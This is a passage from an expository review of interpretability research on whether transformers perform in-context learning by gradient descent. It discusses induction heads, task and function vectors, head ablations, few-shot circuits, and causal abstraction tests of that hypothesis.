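If the model draws $z$ from its own prediction, the average of $z$ is $p$ and the average change is zero. This procedure therefore passes the test, although it gives recent results too much weight and is not Bayesian for exchangeable data. One batch gradient step from zero does produce drift. If its step size makes it predict half the observed average, then 50 results with an average of 0.6 give a prediction of 0.3. After 25 more results drawn from the model's own predictions, the average prediction falls to about 0.245. The drift in language models is therefore compatible with some incomplete forms of gradient descent, and the absence of drift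 would not rule out others.

Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more data. They had each model continue binary sequences repeatedly and measured the spread of the recovery rates that the continuations implied. The spread shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, but more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen little data. Akata and colleagues cite the martingale result, but their experiments on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 measure prediction errors and kernels, so the results do not show whether newer models drift less.

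## Interventions on attention heads and activations in language models

Researchers intervene on a model by changing one internal part and observing the effect on its output. This can show whether that part matters, whereas a high similarity score cannot show that the model uses the quantity being compared. In an ablation, researchers remove a component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average, and measure how much worse the model does. In activation patching, they insert an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

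The gradient descent constructions make exact predictions about interventions. In the worked example's two-layer network, the first demonstration's label entry is −0.2 after layer 1, and the final prediction is 0.24. Overwriting that entry with 0.8 would raise the prediction to 0.54. Overwriting the second demonstration's entry would not change the prediction, because its input has a dot product of zero with the query. Researchers designed the best-known interventions on language models to find out which heads matter for in-context learning and what those heads do, not to test predictions of this kind. The findings still bear on the hypothesis, because gradient descent must fit something to the demonstrations, whereas a model could instead copy from the prompt or recognise a task it already knows.

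### Induction heads

An induction head completes a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token into the next one, so "sat" also carries the information that "cat" came before it.
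2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with the preceding-token information at every earlier position. The best match is "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into the current position, which makes it a more probable next token.

The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, where the heads attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise its predicted probability.

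Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short window early in training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models cannot form them and never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues then let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

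Ablations gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In those without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied partly on examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also helped with a made-up classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and labelled the combination with a number. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination. Olsson and colleagues describe this as "fuzzy" pattern completion, similar to nearest-neighbour prediction. They propose that this process accounts for most in-context learning in large models, but call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

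### Is an induction head a gradient step?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads are a special case of in-context gradient descent. A head in an earlier layer joins each label to its input, as the copying layer does in their construction. It can do this under a causal mask because each token takes information only from the token before it. The induction head would then take the gradient step.

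Apart from its softmax, an induction head can be described as one step of gradient descent. Suppose each token is a vector with a single 1, and each pair of neighbouring tokens is a demonstration, with the earlier token as the input $x_i$ and the later one as the label $y_i$. For the current token $x$, the prediction after one gradient step from zero is the sum of the labels, each multiplied by $\frac{\eta}{N}\, x_i^\top x$. The dot product is 1 where $x_i$ and $x$ are the same token and 0 elsewhere, so the step adds up the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of $x$, as an induction head does.

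But as with kernel smoothers, copying and gradient descent differ only from the second step on, so finding an induction head cannot favour one explanation over the other. Suppose a linear model is given two demonstrations, labelled B and C, whose inputs have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. When the first input recurs, one step with $\eta/N = 0.5$ gives B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.25. Ten steps give 0.97 and 0.03, because the later steps correct for the overlap between the inputs. Gradient descent thus predicts that later layers remove interference from similar tokens and that a head writes less when earlier layers already predict the right answer, neither of which the definition of an induction head requires.

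Von Oswald and colleagues tested neither prediction in a language model. Their abstract presents induction heads as a specific case of gradient descent, which is right for a single step. Over longer runs, the two differ, as the introduction recognizes when it says that the paper's gradient descent mechanism "significantly differs" from copying by induction heads.

In their later paper on next-element prediction, von Oswald and colleagues note that their trained networks bind neighbouring tokens, as the first layer of an induction circuit does. They interpret this step as building a training set for a later optimisation, though an induction circuit needs the same pairs for copying.

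### A task in a single vector

Induction heads copy tokens from the prompt, but many few-shot prompts have answers that do not appear in them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer should be "Yellow". They asked whether a language model compresses the demonstrations into one vector and then applies it to the query.

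To find out, they replaced the query with a dummy such as "Plum" and ran the model on the demonstrations followed by the dummy. They recorded the activation at the final arrow in an intermediate layer and called it the task vector. This vector cannot depend on the real query, which the model had not yet seen. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. The remaining layers had access to the query and the vector, but not to the demonstrations.

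Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks, such as translation, antonyms and capital cities, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. They used separate data to choose the layer, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models.

They also inserted a task vector into a prompt that demonstrated a different task. The table shows accuracy on the demonstrated task without the intervention and on the inserted vector's task with it.

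| Demonstrated task | Inserted task | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, normal run | Accuracy on the inserted task, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector instead of the demonstrations in front of it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give.

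Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to individual attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the labels in a prompt, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task, and replaced only that head's output with its average. The increase in the probability of the correct answer measures how much task information the head carries. In GPT-J, they selected the ten of the 448 heads with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

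They added this vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, English–French translation and country–capital pairs.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with function vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
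| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the figures are shares of those queries. Adding the average activation of a whole layer to GPT-J without demonstrations gave only 9.5% accuracy, which suggests that the selected heads isolate the task much better. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

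### Recognising a task or fitting one

Hendel and colleagues compare a task vector to the parameters of a fitted model. One procedure computes the vector from the demonstrations, and another applies it to the query. Gradient descent is one candidate for the first procedure, but the evidence rules out some ways of implementing it.

In von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 1, the query token holds only its input and a running prediction for that input. If a language model worked this way, the final arrow would hold the answer for "Plum", and patching its activation into another prompt would carry over that answer. Patching a task vector carries over the task instead. This result does not conflict with the constructions of Akyürek and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, which write the fitted weights into the tokens.

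A more general difficulty is that the standard regression methods all predict a weighted sum of the demonstrations' labels. Given the labels "Red" and "Green", they can only return a combination of the vectors for those two words, and there is no reason to expect the vector for "Yellow" to be one. Fitting a map to the capitals of France and Japan cannot produce the capital of Peru either. That answer must come from training, so the demonstrations mainly pick out a relation the model has already learned, as they may in the French example.

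A gradient descent account could still hold if the fitting happens elsewhere. The demonstrations might set a few weights over relations the model already knows, and later layers would apply the relation with the largest weight. Todd and colleagues' results are consistent with later layers applying the relation. Function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and Todd and colleagues infer that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in those layers. But Bayesian inference over known tasks would also produce weights over relations, so these results do not distinguish it from gradient descent.

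The design of these experiments also favours recognition. Pretraining already teaches the tasks, and averaging a function vector over many prompts removes whatever was specific to one set of demonstrations. The method can find a signal for "antonym" but would miss a decision boundary that a model had fitted to one prompt's examples. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one vector, and that they do not explain how the model forms the vector.

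*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to the regression literature, conjecturing that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. That would be a severe compression. For example, one demonstration might map (1, 0) to itself and another (0, 1) to itself. Gradient descent on both learns the identity map. Added together, they become a single demonstration that maps (1, 1) to itself, and the smallest linear map that fits it sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Weighting the sum differently would not recover the identity either, because one demonstration determines a linear map in only one direction. If the conjecture is right, and later layers treat the vector as an ordinary demonstration, the vector holds less information about the task than a full linear fit would.

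Two papers from 2026 question whether a single vector is the right unit. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing the activation at one position does not transfer the identity of a task, and attributes in-context learning to output templates distributed over the prompt. This conflicts with the success of Hendel and colleagues' patches, possibly because demonstrations left in the prompt can restore the original task after the intervention. That would also explain why the inserted tasks in two rows of the first table reached only 77–78%.

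*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks attention heads by their causal effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads on the two lists barely overlap. Patching activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones still identified the same causal heads. The heads that drive the behaviour therefore mostly differ from those that represent the task most consistently across formats, so a function vector may contain more than an abstract description of the function.

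### Which heads matter

Induction heads and function-vector heads are rival explanations of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' method. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

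In seven models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related, since a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads could therefore lower accuracy only because some of them also carry function vectors. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top heads of the other kind intact in each ablation. They replaced the outputs of 1–20% of all heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

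Ablating function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy, even when the model kept its top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. The two kinds of ablation had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap grew with model size.

The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes largely from using different measures of in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt instead used the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, which induction heads predict well, while few-shot prompts often require words that have not appeared in the prompt.

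Part of the result follows from how the researchers selected the heads. A function-vector score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, so we would expect heads with high scores to matter on other few-shot tasks. The induction score, by contrast, measures behaviour on random tokens. The informative finding is that, in larger models, few-shot accuracy hardly depends on induction heads with low function-vector scores.

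If few-shot learning in language models depended on the single gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues attribute to induction heads, removing those heads should have damaged it badly. It did not, which counts against this version of the gradient descent account but does not rule out a similar step in other heads. Todd and colleagues found that their ten heads attend mainly to the labels in the demonstrations, as a head that sums labels would. Their method examines only the last token, so it cannot detect heads that compare demonstrations with one another, which a network running several gradient steps would need to update the demonstrations' errors.

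Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors first had high induction scores, which later fell, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism. Another possibility they raise is that some heads perform both functions, and their attention patterns become less typical of induction as they acquire the second.

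Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The preferred explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that have low induction scores throughout training. Under the alternative, heads with function vectors but little induction should matter less, but the ablations contradict this. Few-shot accuracy also begins to rise around the time induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do, so function-vector heads cannot explain the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

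### Circuits for few-shot prompts

Head scores show where task information travels but not how the model obtains it. Studies of whole circuits try to trace each stage from the demonstrations to the answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for prompts with two examples of an abstract rule. For instance, after the examples "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", the model should complete "cup hat" with "cup". In the proposed circuit, symbol abstraction heads replace words with their roles, A or B. Symbolic induction heads then predict that role A comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word with that role in the current example. Patching supported this order, with effects tied to particular words appearing in a later stage at the final token.

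The middle stage is induction over roles instead of words. The behaviour rules out a gradient step on the words, which would return a mixture of "cat" and "sun". A gradient step on the roles would give the right answer, but as with ordinary induction, it would be indistinguishable from copying the role that came next.

Classification prompts suit the gradient descent account better, because the correct answer is always among the labels in the demonstrations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how a base language model, one not further trained to follow instructions, handles prompts with twelve labelled sentences. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers read each sentence and write its class into the activation of its label token. The model can then look up the label for the query's class, using the classes as keys and the labels as values.

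The lookup is compatible with one gradient step on learned features, as in von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 2. But most of the task is recognising the class of each sentence, which the model can do from pretraining, so the demonstrations only need to link classes to label words. The lookup could follow flipped labels, as larger models do, since it returns whatever label the prompt attached to a class. It should do poorly with random labels, so it cannot by itself explain why some models do well with them.

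The circuit also includes about two dozen heads that lower the score of whichever label appeared last. These heads may be counteracting a bias towards recent labels, or they may be correcting errors as gradient descent does. An error depends on how badly the model predicted a label, not on when the label appeared, so an experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the last label the same and changing whether its sentence makes that label expected or surprising. If the heads lower the label's score equally in both cases, they are probably counteracting the bias. If the reduction depends on how surprising the label is, the circuit contains something closer to the running errors in the gradient descent constructions.

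## What kind of explanation the gradient descent account is

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent sounds like a claim about their algorithm, in Marr's sense, but most of the measurements behind it are of the function a network computes, and a few are of the network's parts.

| Claim | Level | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The network outputs the ridge regression prediction | Computational | Its predictions on many kinds of prompt |
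| The network takes repeated gradient steps on the squared loss | Algorithmic | Its intermediate results, and how later ones depend on earlier ones |
| One block of the attention matrices compares inputs, and one entry sets the step size | Implementational | Its weights, and the effect of changing them |

Matching weights settle the procedure and the function as well, whereas matching predictions leave the procedure open.

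### How claims change level

Von Oswald and colleagues formally hypothesize that in-context learning "is implemented by gradient-based optimization" of a loss built from the prompt. Their section headings make weaker claims about behaviour, that linear attention "can emulate" gradient descent and that trained transformers "do mimic" it. After showing that a trained layer and a gradient step agree in their predictions and derivatives, they write that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", so they also compare the weights.

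That comparison justifies saying that one linear layer implements gradient descent. For deeper networks, where the weights did not match as cleanly, the evidence is about the function they compute, but von Oswald and colleagues still describe these networks as implementing GD++.

Fu and colleagues also draw a conclusion about mechanism from evidence about outputs, in support of a rival algorithm. Their stated research question is what convergence rate the learned algorithm achieves, and both of their similarity measures use only outputs. Yet they call the result a "mechanistic account" and conclude that transformers implement a second-order method. Their layer-by-layer predictions do give evidence beyond the final function, but a readout trained on one layer can extract an estimate that the next layer never uses.

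There are also finer levels than Marr's three. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that programmers can implement stochastic gradient descent in many ways. The Adam optimiser specifies a particular schedule of updates, and an implementation of Adam specifies more, such as a learning rate. "Gradient descent" in a transformer may likewise mean plain steps, steps with a fixed preconditioner, or GD++. A broader definition covers more networks but supports fewer predictions about them. Part of the disagreement over GD++ and Newton iteration is about how much detail two procedures must share to count as the same algorithm.

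### One result, several procedures

A single gradient step from zero weights can equally be described as kernel smoothing or associative recall. A classic linear associative memory stores pairs by summing the products of each label and its input, and retrieves an answer by multiplying the stored matrix by a cue. Von Oswald and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from associative memory, but for this one step the stored matrix and the updated weights are the same, apart from the step size.

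Recall and gradient descent give different results at the second step. In the worked example, a memory queried twice with the same cue adds 0.3 each time and reaches 0.6, while gradient descent corrects its overshoot on the first label and ends at 0.24.

This makes the one-layer experiments harder to interpret than the weight match suggests. A one-layer network is trained only on its prediction for the query, so the errors that the layer leaves in the demonstrations' label entries are not used during training. The layer computes them anyway, because attention applies the same matrices to every token. Von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly with success, which shows that it contains an error-correcting step. It does not show that training selected for that step, because the architecture supplies it along with the first step.

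In deeper networks, many procedures reach the least-squares answer. Limits on depth and width rule out some of them, and the layer-by-layer predictions narrow the choice to methods that estimate an inverse from the prompt. This evidence doesn't show which of these methods a network uses, or whether it uses one that nobody has named.

Each exclusion also applies only to a particular written version of a procedure. A trained network might implement the same procedure differently, for example by spreading a matrix over several tokens or carrying out two textbook steps in one layer. So a network's failure to match a particular construction is weaker evidence against a procedure than a failure to match the procedure's convergence rate.

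### Optimal functions and working parts

Even if nobody ever discovers which procedure a regression-trained transformer uses, one could still say why it makes the predictions it does. Training minimised squared error, and ridge regression with the right penalty is the best predictor on the training tasks. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether this kind of answer explains a system or only describes it.

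Chirimuuta (2018), in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, argues that some efficient-coding explanations are strongly analogous to non-causal explanations in physics and biology. Such an explanation accounts for a property of neurons by showing that it helps them process information efficiently. One much-discussed property is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Circuits in different brain areas appear to do this, perhaps with different biological machinery. Wajnerman Paz (2017) describes efficient-coding explanations as a form of optimality explanation, which biologists often use to explain why a trait exists by showing what it is good for. Rational analysis in psychology uses the same strategy, explaining a mental capacity as a good solution to a problem posed by the environment.

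In-context regression is a favourable case for the optimality account, which predicts how trained models would differ if the task were different. If the noise variance doubles, the best ridge penalty doubles too. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, the trained models moved to the new optimum. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly use a trade-off between fit and complexity to explain when models memorise tasks, without specifying a procedure. Optimality can also explain the behaviour of many networks at once. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in random seed, so a circuit-level description of one model might not apply to another. Yet these models make nearly the same predictions on ordinary prompts, and optimality explains why for all of them.

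Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that a mathematical model from neuroscience explains in a way that the mechanistic framework cannot accommodate. She describes it as a minimal-model explanation, which leaves out details that make no difference to the behaviour in question. On this view, a list of the heads in one transformer would do little to explain why transformers with different depths, widths and seeds all approach ridge regression.

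Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue instead that a model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Otherwise, it merely redescribes the phenomenon. The gradient descent account of the one-layer network meets this requirement, because the step size in the equation corresponds to an entry in the trained matrices, and the dot product of two inputs corresponds to an attention score. For a 16-layer network whose predictions resemble least squares, there is no comparable mapping for the penalty, the running weights or the errors.

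The mechanists' best argument comes from the transformers' failures. Ridge regression does not explain the outsized errors that Garg and colleagues found on rescaled weights, or the flat predictions in the experiments of Naim and colleagues. An explanation based on the training loss does not predict what happens on prompts that never occur in training, where the outcome depends on how the network does its arithmetic.

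Wajnerman Paz argues that efficient-coding models imply a kind of pluralism about explanation, but that mechanists can accept it. Pluralism works well here because why a trained network computes roughly this function, which optimality explains, is mostly a separate question from how it does so and where it will break, which mechanism explains. But a pluralist must still hold the gradient descent claim to the mechanists' standard. Someone who says only that a transformer approaches the best possible prediction has no need to mention gradient descent. Saying that it learns *by* gradient descent is a claim about how it learns, so the running weights or errors have to correspond to something in the network.

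Optimality does lead to gradient descent in the one-layer theorem of Mahankali and colleagues, but this explanation of the procedure depends on a limit of the parts, since one linear attention layer cannot compute an inverse. The LSTMs that Fu and colleagues trained did much worse than the transformers on the same tasks, so the demands of the task can't be the whole explanation there either.

### Changing the weight estimate

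Geiger and colleagues offer a precise version of the demand for a mapping, which they call causal abstraction. They treat a network and an algorithm alike as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level system, here the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

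$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

The usual test uses an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. On a network, this is the same as activation patching. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of diamonds matches a pair of circles because the objects within each pair are identical. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair is identical and then compares the two results. No group of neurons corresponded to either result, but after the activations in a layer were rotated,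 some of the new coordinates did. Replacing those coordinates with their values from another input changed the network's answer as expected from the algorithm.

The variables in the gradient descent account are the successive weight estimates $w_0, w_1, w_2$ and so on. Each estimate after $w_0$ depends on the previous one and the demonstrations, and the output is the last estimate applied to the query. The test is to change the estimate after layer $k$ and check whether the account correctly predicts the transformer's output.

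In the worked example, changing the first label from 1 to 3 changes the weight estimate after one step from (1.2, 0.9) to (1.8, 0.9). If the new estimate replaces the old one during a run on the original prompt, the second gradient step still uses the original labels. The new weights predict 1.8 for the example labeled 1 and 2.7 for the example labeled 3, so the second step moves them to (1.65, 0.99), which predict 0.66 for the query.

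Another procedure makes the same predictions as two gradient steps on every prompt but gives a different answer here. It computes both increments directly from the original labels and adds them, without comparing the first estimate with the demonstrations before adding the second.

| Procedure | Original prompt | Prompt with first label 3 | Original prompt with the other prompt's estimate after step 1 |
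|---|---|---|---|
| Two gradient steps | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.66 |
| Two increments from the original labels | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.84 |

Comparing ordinary predictions could not tell these procedures apart, however unusual the prompts. The intervention distinguishes them because it shows whether the second step responds to an error in the first.

The two-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues stores running errors instead of weights, so an experimenter can't write in new weights directly. After layer 1 processes the original prompt, the label entries of the two demonstrations and the query are −0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. To install the weights (1.8, 0.9), the experimenter has to calculate the errors those weights would leave on the original labels and replace the entries with −0.8, 0.3 and −0.9. Layer 2 then produces 0.66, the expected output.

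Cruder patches give misleading results. Copying all three entries from the second prompt gives 1.26, because the copied errors contain that prompt's label as well as its weights. Copying only the query's entry gives 0.84, the same value the procedure would produce without error correction. So an experimenter who patches only the last token, as the task vector and function vector studies did, could wrongly conclude that a network running exact gradient descent does not correct its errors.

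### When any algorithm fits any network

The test needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and the result depends on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any map is allowed, the test is trivial, because any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.

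This is because a sufficiently flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations identify the whole prompt, the map can recover the prompt, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and, after the intervention, write in an activation that leads to the required output. In a regression-trained transformer, such a map could find running weights for gradient descent. A different map could equally well find the variables of any other procedure with the same predictions, including the one without error correction in the table above.

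Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also arises in practice. They trained maps of increasing flexibility and measured how often the network's output after an interchange intervention agreed with the algorithm's. In small networks with random weights, flexible maps reached over 80% agreement on a pair-comparison task. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, agreement was perfect even for randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

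Allowing only linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode their variables linearly, can be too strict, as von Oswald and colleagues' construction shows. Calculating the weight estimate from the running errors requires multiplying by a matrix that depends on the prompt's inputs, which no fixed linear map can do. A linear search for weights would therefore miss gradient descent in a network that performs it exactly. A search for running errors would find it without any transformation, since the label entries are the errors, so the result depends on which form of the algorithm the experimenter writes down.

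Linear maps can also be too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined feature between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number. In trained models, they found such spurious features for agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

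A similar problem could arise in a transformer trained on regression. If a layer holds a readable copy of the weights that later layers ignore, a map could connect the copy to some direction that shifts the output. But the gradient descent test is harder to pass this way than a test of the choice between "is" and "are", because the shift must have the right size for every query. Replacing (1.2, 0.9) with (1.8, 0.9) should raise the example's prediction by 0.42 but leave the prediction for the query (0, 1) unchanged. A direction that shifts every prediction by the same amount would fail.

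Geiger and colleagues reply directly to the 2025 theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation would let almost any physical object implement almost any program. Others would tighten the definition, but Geiger and colleagues accept the consequence. They grant that a network may well implement an algorithm under some contorted map, since the map does let one fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a true claim about implementation need not be a good explanation, and in their view a good explanation usually helps to predict behaviour beyond the cases already studied. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, for example when a price appeared in a different currency. A contorted map fitted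 to one set of prompts would help little with such predictions.

This reply fits Sutter and colleagues' own caveat. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The natural safeguard is therefore to test a map on prompts unlike those used to fit it, although this does not help to choose among maps that all generalise. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a network and an algorithm are in general not unique.

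The gradient descent account generalises well for the single linear layer, which matched a gradient step even on rescaled inputs, but badly for the larger transformers, which departed from it on large labels. Geiger and colleagues allow that a simple algorithm that fits a network imperfectly may explain more than a complicated one that fits it exactly, and that one could then treat the departures as errors. "Gradient descent, with arithmetic that fails outside the training range" might be such an explanation, but it would have to predict where the failures begin.

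### Which studies come near the test

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. The probes that Akyürek and colleagues trained and the layer-by-layer predictions of Fu and colleagues address only the first condition.

The weight match for one linear layer comes closer to an intervention, because someone who knows all the weights can calculate the result of any intervention without performing it. Applying the trained layer repeatedly is also close to an intervention. Each repetition gives the layer running errors that did not occur in training, and the falling loss showed that the layer reduced them.

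Deeper linear transformers would suit the full test. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that the label entries in these models have the form $a\,y_i - u^\top x_i$ for a demonstration and $-u^\top x$ for the query, where the vector $u$ acts as the weight estimate. To replace $u$ with $u'$, an experimenter would subtract $(u' - u)^\top x$ from every token's label entry, using that token's original input. This map cannot overfit, because it is derived from a proof rather than trained. It remains open whether later layers respond to a changed $u$ as gradient descent, GD++ or the noise-sensitive variants would.

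GPT-2-style models have no such formula, so an experimenter would have to learn the map and could then test it on other label scales, prompt lengths and queries.

In language models, the interventions of Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues come closest in form to a test of the gradient descent account. But the variable they replaced was the identity of a task, so they tested whether the model identifies the task and then applies it, not whether it fits the examples in steps. Zhou and colleagues' attempt to find prediction errors inside Llama models is closer in content, though the signal they found did not account for the error-driven pattern in the models' behaviour.

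Before researchers can fully test the gradient descent account in a language model by changing a weight estimate, the account needs to define the implicit model's inputs, labels and weights when the prompt is ordinary text. In regression experiments, the experimenter chooses them. For a prompt like "maison → house", von Oswald and colleagues suggest a linear model on learned features, but they do not say which features or which layers, so researchers do not yet know which activation to change or what output to expect.
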